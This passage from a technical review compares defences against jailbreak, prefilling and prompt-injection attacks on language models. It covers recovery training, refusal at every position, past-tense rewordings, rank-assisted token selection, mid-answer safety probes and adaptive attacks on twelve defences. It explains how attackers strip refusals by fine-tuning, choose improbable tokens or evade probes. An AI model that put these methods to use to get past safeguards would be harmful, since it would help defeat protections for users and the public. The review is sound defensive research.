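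### The cost in usefulness, and what fine-tuning undoes

The training had little effect on the model's performance on ordinary tasks. In AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and some rose.

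Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, and ordinary refusal training offers very little protection against this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six weight updates its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. They then repeated several kinds of fine-tuning on the retrained model. The table gives the rate of harmful answers afterwards:

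| Fine-tuning data | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an assistant that obeys every order | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training largely prevented fine-tuning on harmless tasks from accidentally damaging the model's refusals. When someone chose the fine-tuning data to remove the refusals, the model still gave harmful answers more than half of the time. The ICLR version of the paper describes the overall gain in durability as slight.

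Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning loss that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer close to those of the safety-trained model. With this loss, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%. The loss suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, since the company can impose it, but it cannot protect a downloaded model, because the attacker chooses the loss. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples as one reason to consider deep alignment an open problem.

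### Teaching a refusal at every position

Later researchers still wanted models to refuse at any point in an answer, but they changed the training loss. The methods below act on the model's output tokens, unlike DeepRefusal and ReFAT, which disturb its internal states during training.

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, developed decoupled refusal training. It includes refusals after harmful openings, much as Qi's method does, with cut-off points anywhere in the harmful answer. It also adds the term

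$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

which teaches the model to make "sorry" the next token at every position of the harmful answer. A cut-off example teaches one switch from harm to refusal. With this term, a harmful answer of 300 tokens teaches 300 of them.

Yuan and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama 3 70B, starting from the base model. Of the attacks in the table, the completion attack removes the chat formatting so that the model treats the request as text to continue. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request over several rounds.

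| Training | Completion attack | AutoDAN | CodeAttack | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 95.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| With refusals after harmful openings | 25.0% | 36.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 12.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.5% | 24.0% |

Training on harmful openings alone helped greatly against the completion attack, which also makes the model continue a text already in progress. It did not help against CodeAttack or PAIR. This agrees only partly with Qi's experiment, in which CodeAttack's success rate fell by 29 points. However, Qi started from a different model that had already had thorough safety training.

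Adding "sorry" at every position made the model much more resistant to all four attacks, including PAIR, which adjusts its wording to the target's answers. The gain came from using the same stored answers more thoroughly, and the training still doesn't search for the current model's weaknesses, so this is a considerable success for augmentation.

Some of the improvement probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds. On XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for over-refusal, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data lowered the rate on the remaining prompts to 18.0%, but the average success rate across six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. This fix may work less well on harmless requests that don't resemble those in XSTest.

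Yuan and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at the defence itself. They supplied an opening that already contained an apology, in case the model would then act as if it had already refused, but the model stayed safe on every request. They wrote this opening by hand and didn't optimise it, so the test provides little evidence about how the model would respond to openings found by search. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks remain a risk.

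### Making the harmful answer less likely

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combine refusals after harmful openings with a term that pushes down the harmful answer:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The second term falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable than it was originally, and flattens out once it is much less probable, which keeps the training stable.

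Zhao and colleagues separate the two goals because direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, ties them together. DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. Its gradient fades once the gap is wide enough, even if the refusal is still improbable. In the dual-objective loss, the training signal for refusing doesn't depend on that gap. A weighted version also gives more influence to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot".

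Their comparison includes Qi's recovery training, which makes it an independent test of that method on a newer model. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Recovery training | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| Dual-objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| Dual-objective, weighted | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

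Recovery training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 87% and of GCG attacks by 53%, close to the 92% and 50% that Qi and colleagues measured on HEx-PHI. It barely affected multi-turn attacks, which lead a conversation from a harmless topic to a harmful one over several exchanges. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data lacked long conversations. The refusal rate on XSTest went from 40.9% to 39.6%, so recovery training did not increase over-refusal on this test.

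Zhao and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that success at prefilling is a reliable guide to a model's overall robustness, which they base on the methods ranking similarly across attacks. With DPO, prefilling succeeded 21.0% of the time, three times the rate with recovery training, but GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time, slightly less than with recovery training. Representation rerouting, which alters the model's internal processing of harmful text, allowed prefilling to succeed 33.8% of the time, yet it had by far the lowest rates for GCG (4.5%) and multi-turn attacks (21.3%). Developers who chose a defence by its prefilling score would have ranked representation rerouting well below recovery training.

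### Incomplete safety learning

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow refusals to a training signal that weakens over the course of the answer. An early token influences every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive gradients from many parts of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. They argue that safety training therefore leaves the later part of the answer undertrained, and they propose completing the training there.

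To find the unfinished places, they look for base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. On harmful requests, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions of an answer and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 respectively on harmless requests. Most were punctuation, line breaks and common words.

These tokens probably don't mark places where learning is incomplete. Probabilities add up to one, so training that makes some tokens more probable must make others less probable, and those become base-favoured however complete the training was. The counts were also highest at the start of the answer, where safety training had changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the early tokens to competing pressures during training and only the later ones to a weak signal, so the count alone can't distinguish a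 well-trained position from a neglected one.

Suppressing the tokens made prefilling attacks less successful, whatever the tokens represent. Bach and colleagues first did this while the model was generating text, lowering each token's score in proportion to the base model's preference for it. The success rate of four-token prefilling on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because this method requires running two models at once, they then built the effect into training. One part of the loss penalises large scores for the 100 tokens the base model most favours at each position. The other makes the model imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which extends the change that safety training had already made.

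Against longer prefills, the trained version lowered the success rate from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues compared it with recovery training:

| Training | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% | 51.0% ± 42.9 |
| Recovery training | 0.8% | 1.6% ± 3.6 |
| Bach's method | 0.5% | 0.4% ± 0.9 |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to favour either method. The comparison with Qi's experiment is more important. Both groups attacked a recovery-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with GCG and tested it on AdvBench, but Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 19.0%, while Bach and colleagues measured 1.6%.

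The treatment of failed runs may explain much of the discrepancy. A spread of 42.9 points around a mean of 51.0% suggests that some runs against the original model worked almost every time and others hardly at all. Qi and colleagues discarded the seven weakest of their ten runs, as an attacker would. An average that includes failed runs partly measures how often GCG gets stuck, so a defence could lower it just by making the search less reliable. The two groups may also have trained their models differently. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the higher figure is the safer estimate of what GCG can do against recovery training.

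### Adding past-tense requests to the training data

Augmenting the request raises the same question of coverage. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse it when it is reworded as a question about how people did such things in the past. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each of 100 requests up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any rewording got a harmful answer.

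With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. It reached 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% on Llama 3 8B, the most resistant of the eight models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rate on GPT-4o was 65%. A known and much more complex attack used text that other researchers had optimised with GCG on an older model. By the same judge's count, it worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o.

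R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG, did worst, at 98%. It was a weak model to begin with and complied with 23% of the direct requests. Its training covered optimised strings, and the protection evidently didn't extend to changes of grammar.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to close the gap with augmentation. They took 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired each with a refusal, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of these and ordinary conversations. They tested the result on past-tense versions of the other 50 requests, and measured over-refusal on harmless requests about similar topics:

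| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (all 100 requests) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples stopped the attack on requests the model had not seen in training, but over-refusal rose sharply. When such examples made up 2% of the training mixture, attack successes fell by two thirds and over-refusal rose by only three percentage points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

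The fix generalised from one set of past-tense requests to another. Both sets came from the same rewording program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to judge requests regardless of their wording or just learned to refuse past-tense questions on these topics. The rise in over-refusal hints at the second explanation. Future-tense rewordings could have tested this, since they had succeeded on 25% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo before the fine-tuning, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no future-tense results for the fine-tuned models.

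They suspect that refusals carry over between languages because a model represents the same idea similarly in each, but has to represent past and present differently. If so, developers would need to find each distinction of this kind and supply training examples for it. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which extends the past-tense attack to models that handle images as well as text, attributes the weakness to refusal data written mostly in the present tense and offers its own past-tense requests as additional training examples. An attacker can then look for a rewording that the new examples don't cover.

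## Follow-up tests of recovery training: longer prefills and attacker-chosen tokens

Qi and colleagues trained their model to recover from harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on openings of 5 and 40. Two later groups tested the same kind of training under conditions it didn't cover. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, wrote the first 500 tokens of the answer and found that a recovery-trained model still refused about half the time, while the original model almost never did. Vega and Singh (2026), in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, let the attacker choose every token. They obtained harmful answers by picking tokens that the training had made improbable but left near the top of the model's ranking.

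### Openings of up to 2,500 tokens

Models with good safety training rarely write long harmful answers, so Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model until it answered every request in four benchmarks. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers cut each answer off at a chosen length, between tens of tokens and 2,500, and had the model under test continue from there. They counted the continuation as a refusal if its first 50 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

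They tested recovery-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma after 500-token openings, so higher is better:

| Requests | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |

With 100-token openings, the longest in Qi's training, the recovery-trained Gemma refused about 90% of the time.

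These figures are approximate because they rely on keyword matching, which counts a model that recovers after 60 tokens as a failure and one that apologises but continues answering as a success. The remaining 39% to 53% therefore does not measure the rate of harmful answers. The original model's near-zero rates still suggest that stock phrases rarely appeared by chance.

Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model that Anthropic released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. Zhang and colleagues describe it as strongly deep-aligned, but Anthropic has not published how it was trained. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it learned from anything like recovery examples, and the result doesn't establish how well such training works. According to Anthropic's documentation, some newer Claude models return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer,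 so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

### A large gain, or a failure point moved further along

Recovery training raised the refusal rate from almost zero to about half on openings five times as long as the longest in Qi's recipe. The model evidently learned something more general than a rule about the first 100 tokens. But Zhang and colleagues see an arms race in which the developer trains on openings of a certain length and the attacker writes a longer one.

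Their reading is right for worst-case robustness. The attacker chooses the length, so a 90% refusal rate at 100 tokens gives little protection if 500 tokens are just as easy to supply. But the experiment doesn't show that developers can't defend against longer prefills. Qi and colleagues had already found that training with a wider range of cut-off points made 40-token prefilling much less successful, and training on openings of 2,500 tokens might extend the protection again.

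In Young's theory, whether a long enough prefill can defeat recovery training depends on how the training penalty changes along the answer. The penalty for failing to recover at position $t$ is $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\mu$ sets its strength and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the penalty shrinks with each token, and a long enough prefill brings the chance of recovery back towards that of the original model. Doubling $\mu$ then delays the failure by only $\log 2/\log(1/\gamma)$ tokens, or 69 tokens at $\gamma = 0.99$. If $\gamma$ equals 1 and the penalty is strong enough, no prefill is long enough to have this effect, provided that the original model always had some minimum chance of recovering. Qi's recipe resembles a penalty that stops at token 100, so any later recovery depends on generalisation.

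Other defences also protect less as the prefill gets longer. In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes down a decision before it replies. In one test, the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal and then wrote the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model stayed mostly safe after short prefills but became less safe as they grew. The trained Qwen3 model was only slightly safer than its untrained counterpart, and this advantage shrank with longer prefills.

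Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, offer a possible explanation. They tracked two signals in models' internal states as the models read a harmful opening, one associated with refusal words and the other with words for harm. Both signals weakened, and by the end the refusal signal had fallen to its usual level for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still detectable. These models had ordinary safety training, so the measurements don't show what recovery training changes.

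An attacker who uses a long opening must first obtain 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from another model that already answered everything, and an attacker with such a model may not need the target at all. This limitation matters less if the target knows more than the other model. It also matters less for shorter openings, since Claude Sonnet 4 continued at length after 100 to 200 tokens of generic text with little harmful detail.

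### Optimised prompts and harmless fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also ran four attacks that leave the answer alone and change the request. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they used TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewordings and discards the unpromising ones. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests before and after recovery training:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
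| GCG | 72% → 34% | 56% → 18% |
| AutoDAN | 58% → 2% | 92% → 94% |
| PAIR | 18% → 6% | 70% → 60% |
| TAP | 40% → 6% | 88% → 78% |

On 100 JailbreakBench requests, recovery training roughly halved GCG's success rate against Llama 2, to 34%, similar to the reduction in Qi's test on HEx-PHI. That is still far above the 1.6% that Bach and colleagues measured on the same base model, which is another reason to distrust the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they optimised the prompts again after the training. If they reused the old prompts, an attacker who optimised new ones against the trained model could do better.

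On Gemma, the training helped against GCG but hardly at all against the three attacks that reword the request. GCG is designed to force a compliant opening, the situation that recovery examples cover. A rewording can disguise the harm, so that neither the request nor the answer resembles the training data. Llama 2 improved against all four attacks, but Zhang and colleagues report that it also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Gemma's refusal rate on the harmless prompts of XSTest fell slightly, from 14.0% to 12.8%. Some of Llama 2's improvement may therefore reflect greater general caution, though two models are too few to establish this.

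Harmless fine-tuning can also erase the ability to recover. After 50 training steps on Alpaca's harmless instructions, Gemma's refusal rate with 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found recovery training protected refusals well during harmless fine-tuning, but they measured answers to direct requests. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning preserves refusals at the start of an answer but removes the ability to begin refusing later. A company that customises a recovery-trained model would miss this loss if it tested only direct requests.

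### Improbable tokens that keep a high rank

In the tests so far, the attacker writes a prompt or the start of the response, and the model generates the rest. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also intervene at every step, because the program that picks each token doesn't have to follow the model's probabilities.

In an invented example, a model generates the next token after a harmful opening. Tokens A, B and C would continue the opening, and R1 and R2 would begin a refusal. Before the training, each of the thousands of other tokens has a probability below 0.4%.

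| Next token | Probability before | Rank before | Probability after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.61% | 3 |
| B | 25% | 2 | 0.30% | 4 |
| C | 15% | 3 | 0.18% | 5 |
| R1 | 0.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 1 |
| R2 | 0.4% | 5 | 39.5% | 2 |
| All others together | 9% | – | 0.11% | – |

Recovery training has cut the combined probability of A, B and C from 90% to 1.1%, though each has dropped only two places in the ranking of next tokens. If the model samples normally and faces the same odds for ten steps in a row, the chance that it continues the harmful text at every step is less than one in $10^{19}$, but an attacker who chooses the tokens can pick A each time.

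The training loss allows this because, at each position, it depends only on the probability of the refusal token in the training example. If that probability is 99%, the loss is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, whether the remaining 1% belongs to harmful continuations or to nonsense. The loss therefore doesn't require a harmful token to rank below a meaningless one. The gradient does push every other token down, but in proportion to its current probability, so it barely affects a token at 0.6%.

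Young's exact solution has the same property. It multiplies the probability of every recovery token by $e^{b}$, where $b$ is the penalty's weight, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one, so the other tokens keep their order relative to each other. The table uses this formula with $b = 9$. An experiment is still needed to find out what a trained model does, because the formula only describes what the objective allows.

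Vega and Singh extracted harmful content from models fine-tuned on recovery examples, using a rank-assisted prefilling attack. At each step, the attack skips likely refusals among the model's 20 most probable tokens and selects a low-probability token that leads towards a harmful answer. It needs no gradients or further training. The attack would fail if refusals or harmless tokens filled all 20 places, so its success implies that a few refusal tokens had taken most of the probability, with tokens useful to the attacker ranked just below them.

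Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, had already noted that safety-trained models concentrate their refusals in the most probable answers. They define a worst case over the answers that a model can give to one fixed prompt. The question is whether any harmful answer $\hat r$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\hat r \mid \text{prompt}) \;\ge\; \epsilon\, L_n$$

where $n$ is the answer's length in tokens, $L_n$ is the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens of an answer sampled from the model, and the tester chooses $\epsilon$. The factor $L_n$ is needed because every long answer has a tiny probability. A recovery-trained model could pass at a large $\epsilon$ and fail at a small one. Someone who picks the tokens isn't bound by any threshold of this kind, since the improbability of an answer no longer makes it hard to obtain. A tester can't check all the possibilities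 either. With 20 choices at each of 20 steps, there are about $10^{26}$ of them.

### A second safety check partway through the answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix that does not change the model's weights. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text in which formatting tokens mark the start of each turn. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

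Any-Depth Alignment applies this in two ways. In the rethinking version, the program pauses at regular intervals, adds the marker to a copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses in the copy, the program ends the real answer; otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. In the probe version, a simple classifier uses the model's internal state at the inserted marker to predict whether the answer has become harmful, so the model doesn't write any extra tokens.

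After 500-token openings, Gemma 2 9B refused 79.2% to 93.6% of the time with the rethinking version and at least 99.7% of the time with the probe. Outsiders can't read Claude Sonnet 4's internal states, but an imitation of the inserted marker restored its refusal rate to 90% or more. With the probe, the four prompt attacks on AdvBench succeeded on average 1.5% to 5.0% of the time across the five models tested. With the rethinking version, their average success rate ranged from 4.5% on Llama 2 to 60.0% on Ministral 8B, because that version works only as well as the model's existing refusals.

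The probe had an advantage in the prefilling tests because, according to the paper's appendix, the same jailbroken GPT model wrote both the openings and the harmful answers in the probe's training data. Yang and colleagues removed this overlap by taking 500-token openings from a different model. The table gives their results for the probe, using StrongREJECT requests to measure attack success and XSTest prompts to measure over-refusal. Two models, WildGuard and DeepSeek, judged whether an answer was a refusal.

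| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal, WildGuard | Over-refusal, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 8.4% | 6.8% → 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% → 0.0% | 4.0% → 21.2% | 2.8% → 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% → 1.3% | 6.0% → 40.8% | 4.4% → 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% → 8.9% | 12.0% → 60.4% | 9.2% → 12.8% |

The protection held up on openings written by another author. Its effect on refusals of harmless prompts is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues reported that the probe flagged only 0.4% of XSTest prompts on Gemma 2. Refusals rose far more than that on three of these four models when counted with WildGuard, but hardly at all when counted with DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues also had to train the probes for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 themselves, which may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' result.

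Yang and colleagues' own defence, J-Anchor, records the refusal signal before the model reads the opening and raises it whenever it falls too low. With J-Anchor, attack success after 500-token openings was at most 2.5% on three models and reached 11.5% on Qwen3 8B.

GCG and the other attacks try to make a model comply, but neither team ran an attack that also tried to keep the probe's score low. An attacker with access to the weights and the probe could compute gradients of that score and include it in the search. One result suggests that the probe can miss even attacks that don't target it. After 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma 2, AutoDAN's success rate against the probe rose from 2% to 34%, and after 200 steps it was 42%.

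Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that whoever runs the model can also leave the check out, and they recommend it for services where the operator controls the software. Such an operator could reject prefilled answers, so the check would be useful there mainly against prompt attacks. It does not protect a downloaded model, where long openings and token choice are hardest to prevent.

### Weakening the pull of the harmful opening

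Vega and Singh's repair, PRESTO (short for "prefill attention stopping"), works during training by regularising the attention that the model gives to a harmful opening. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the opening has less influence, the prediction should depend more on the request. A harmful request on its own makes many different refusals likely, so harmful continuations should then lose rank as well as probability.

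Across three open models, PRESTO lowered the mean StrongREJECT score under the rank-assisted attack by a factor of 4.7 at best. StrongREJECT grades how useful and specific a harmful answer is, so a lower score is better for the defender. We can't tell how much harm remains from the factor alone, because a fall from 0.94 to 0.20 and a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 would both be 4.7-fold reductions.

A separate experiment supports the idea behind PRESTO. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) blocked attention to a short compliant opening during the early part of the answer in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refusals rose by 21 percentage points, and blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. In a version without safety training, the same intervention cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. The opening therefore seems to work mainly because language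 models tend to continue a text, and weakening that tendency restores refusals only if the model has learned to refuse. Kwon intervened while the model was running, so the experiment does not test PRESTO's training.

The rank-assisted attack was designed against the older recovery training, so the factor of 4.7 is weak evidence of how PRESTO would hold up against an attacker who plans around it. Such an attacker might look beyond the top 20 tokens or search several steps ahead. PRESTO is trained into the weights, so someone who downloads the model can't leave it out as they could an external check. They could still try to remove it by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues removed ordinary refusals this way with only 100 harmful examples.

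Lyu and colleagues tried a simple version of their proposed adversarial training, in which the search only picks the worst of several randomly placed harmful insertions. They report that even this weak search improved resistance to such insertions and gave competitive results against prefilling.

### What each attacker must control

Vega and Singh's result applies only to attackers who control decoding (the choice of each token), as anyone who runs downloaded weights does. A hosted service could unintentionally give users much of this control if it accepted prefilled answers and displayed the most probable next tokens. In the long-prefill tests, the attacker needs less control, since they write only the beginning of the answer. None of these results apply to a service that accepts only a user's request.

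The results for GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP apply more widely because these attacks produce ordinary text that any user can submit. For a text-only service, AutoDAN's 94% success rate against Gemma is therefore more worrying than any finding about how Gemma ranks tokens.

Someone with the weights has other options, including fine-tuning the refusals away. Token choice still matters because it takes few resources. A developer who releases a recovery-trained model can't assume that an attacker needs training data, gradients or much computing power to get past its refusals.

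## Language model defences tested by attackers who adapt

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Three of the 12 relied on extra training, and these failed almost every time. The study did not test recovery training, so it provides only indirect evidence about it.

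### Four ways to look for an attack

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient search, the method behind GCG, unreliable on text. They used it against only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

A language model trained with reinforcement learning attacked four defences. It made 32 runs of five attempts at each target, and training then favoured the kinds of text that had scored well. The score depended partly on the probability the defended model assigned to the desired answer, so this attack requires access to output probabilities.

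They attacked the other eight with an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800. The search requires only the system's visible behaviour. More than 500 people also attacked these defences by hand in an online competition they ran with $20,000 in prizes.

Knowing how a defence works can help the attacker a lot. MELON, for example, runs an AI agent a second time without the user's task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time without details of this design and 95% with them.

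Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because a search can exploit flaws in the program that scores its attempts. In one case, repeating a phrase many times raised the attacker's score without exposing any real weakness.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer, but in a prompt injection, the user is innocent and a third party has planted instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) give the example of a job applicant who hides a request for a top score in a résumé. They point out that safety training can't catch this because the planted instruction doesn't look harmful.

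Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection, which is easier to defend against in one respect, because developers can generate correct training answers automatically. The right response to a planted instruction is whatever the model would have done without it. A harmful request has no such clean version, so someone has to decide which requests the model should refuse.

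### StruQ and Meta SecAlign

StruQ puts the developer's instructions and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers, and a program deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. StruQ also fine-tuned a model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction planted in the data, and the model learned to ignore the planted instructions. This training is augmentation because the planted instructions were chosen in advance.

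Their own tests showed that optimised attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones. On a Llama model, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. The training cut TAP's success rate from 97% to 9%, but GCG's only from 97% to 58%. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make the model print a chosen phrase, it succeeded in every case they tried.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, also trained on planted instructions, but used preference training (DPO) to favour answering the user's task over answering the planted instruction. They found that a fixed training distribution can easily teach a model the wrong lesson. An earlier method always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. That model completed 15.5% of the ordinary tasks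 in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning raised this to 84.5%.

With the improved data, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 1.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter Llama, down from 14.7%. When Nasr and colleagues reran the test, the rate was 5%, and their evolutionary search reached 96%. The training did slow the attacker down, since successful attacks took a median of 37 attempts, compared with 14 on the untreated Llama. A revised version of the Meta SecAlign paper acknowledges that the model can't resist strong adaptive attacks and reports a 47.1% success rate for GCG on another benchmark.

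### Where Circuit Breakers belongs

Nasr and colleagues group Circuit Breakers with StruQ and Meta SecAlign as defences that train against existing attacks. They describe all three as generating adversarial examples and adding them to the training data. But Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call their method attack-agnostic and present it as an alternative to adversarial training.

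The method, also called representation rerouting, acts on the model's internal states while it processes text. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's internal state on text $x$ and $h(x)$ the state of the model in training. For harmful texts $x_s$ and harmless texts $x_r$, training minimises

$$c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big)\;+\;c_r\,\big\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\big\|$$

where $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights that change over the course of training. The first term makes the new states on harmful text perpendicular to the old ones, so the model can no longer use them to continue the text. The second keeps the states on harmless text unchanged. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests and trained on the harmful answers alone, so the data contained no jailbreaks. Known attacks came in only when they chose the training settings.

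The classification is therefore wrong about the data, but the method, like augmentation, still depends on how well its examples cover the possible cases. Zou and colleagues argue that a developer only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, not anticipate every attack. However, the examples are fixed in advance, and training never searches for the harmful text that the current model handles worst.

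In the original tests of circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time, prefilling 3.3%, and an attack that changes the vectors representing the input tokens 9.6%. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the vector attack with a different optimiser and starting point and succeeded 51.7% of the time. This rose to 100% when they collected 20 answers per request instead of one. The same attack also succeeded every time on three ordinary models, and they consider it unrealistic against a hosted service, where attackers can't edit the vectors. A year later, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker also reached 100% using ordinary text, which doesn't require access to the vectors.

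This is the closest the study comes to testing recovery training. Representation rerouting and recovery training both train on harmful answers and aim to stop the model partway through one. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, representation rerouting resisted GCG better. If it failed completely against a trained attacker, recovery training would probably do badly too. But recovery training was much better against prefilling in that comparison, so the two defences have different weaknesses, and only a direct test could show how badly recovery training would do.

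### How far the comparison with images holds

Nasr and colleagues write that these failures mirror those of image classifiers, where training on stored or weak perturbations also collapsed under adaptive attack. The comparison is convincing on the limits of static tests. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% when the attacker could search for new attacks. Similarly, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had weaknesses that were not apparent from its 86% accuracy against borrowed perturbations.

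Robustness is less precisely defined for language models than for image models. Image researchers could train and test on the same agreed set of changes. Text has no such set, so a developer who searches for attacks during training must choose where to look, and an attacker can search elsewhere.

The tests also differ in strength. Gradient attacks on images take little compute and find errors far better than people do, so a network that withstands them within the agreed limit has passed a demanding test. Automated attacks on text are much weaker. On 29 AgentDojo scenarios attempted by both people and the evolutionary search, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people took part and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios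 more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a low success rate in an automated test of a language model could just mean that the search was poor.

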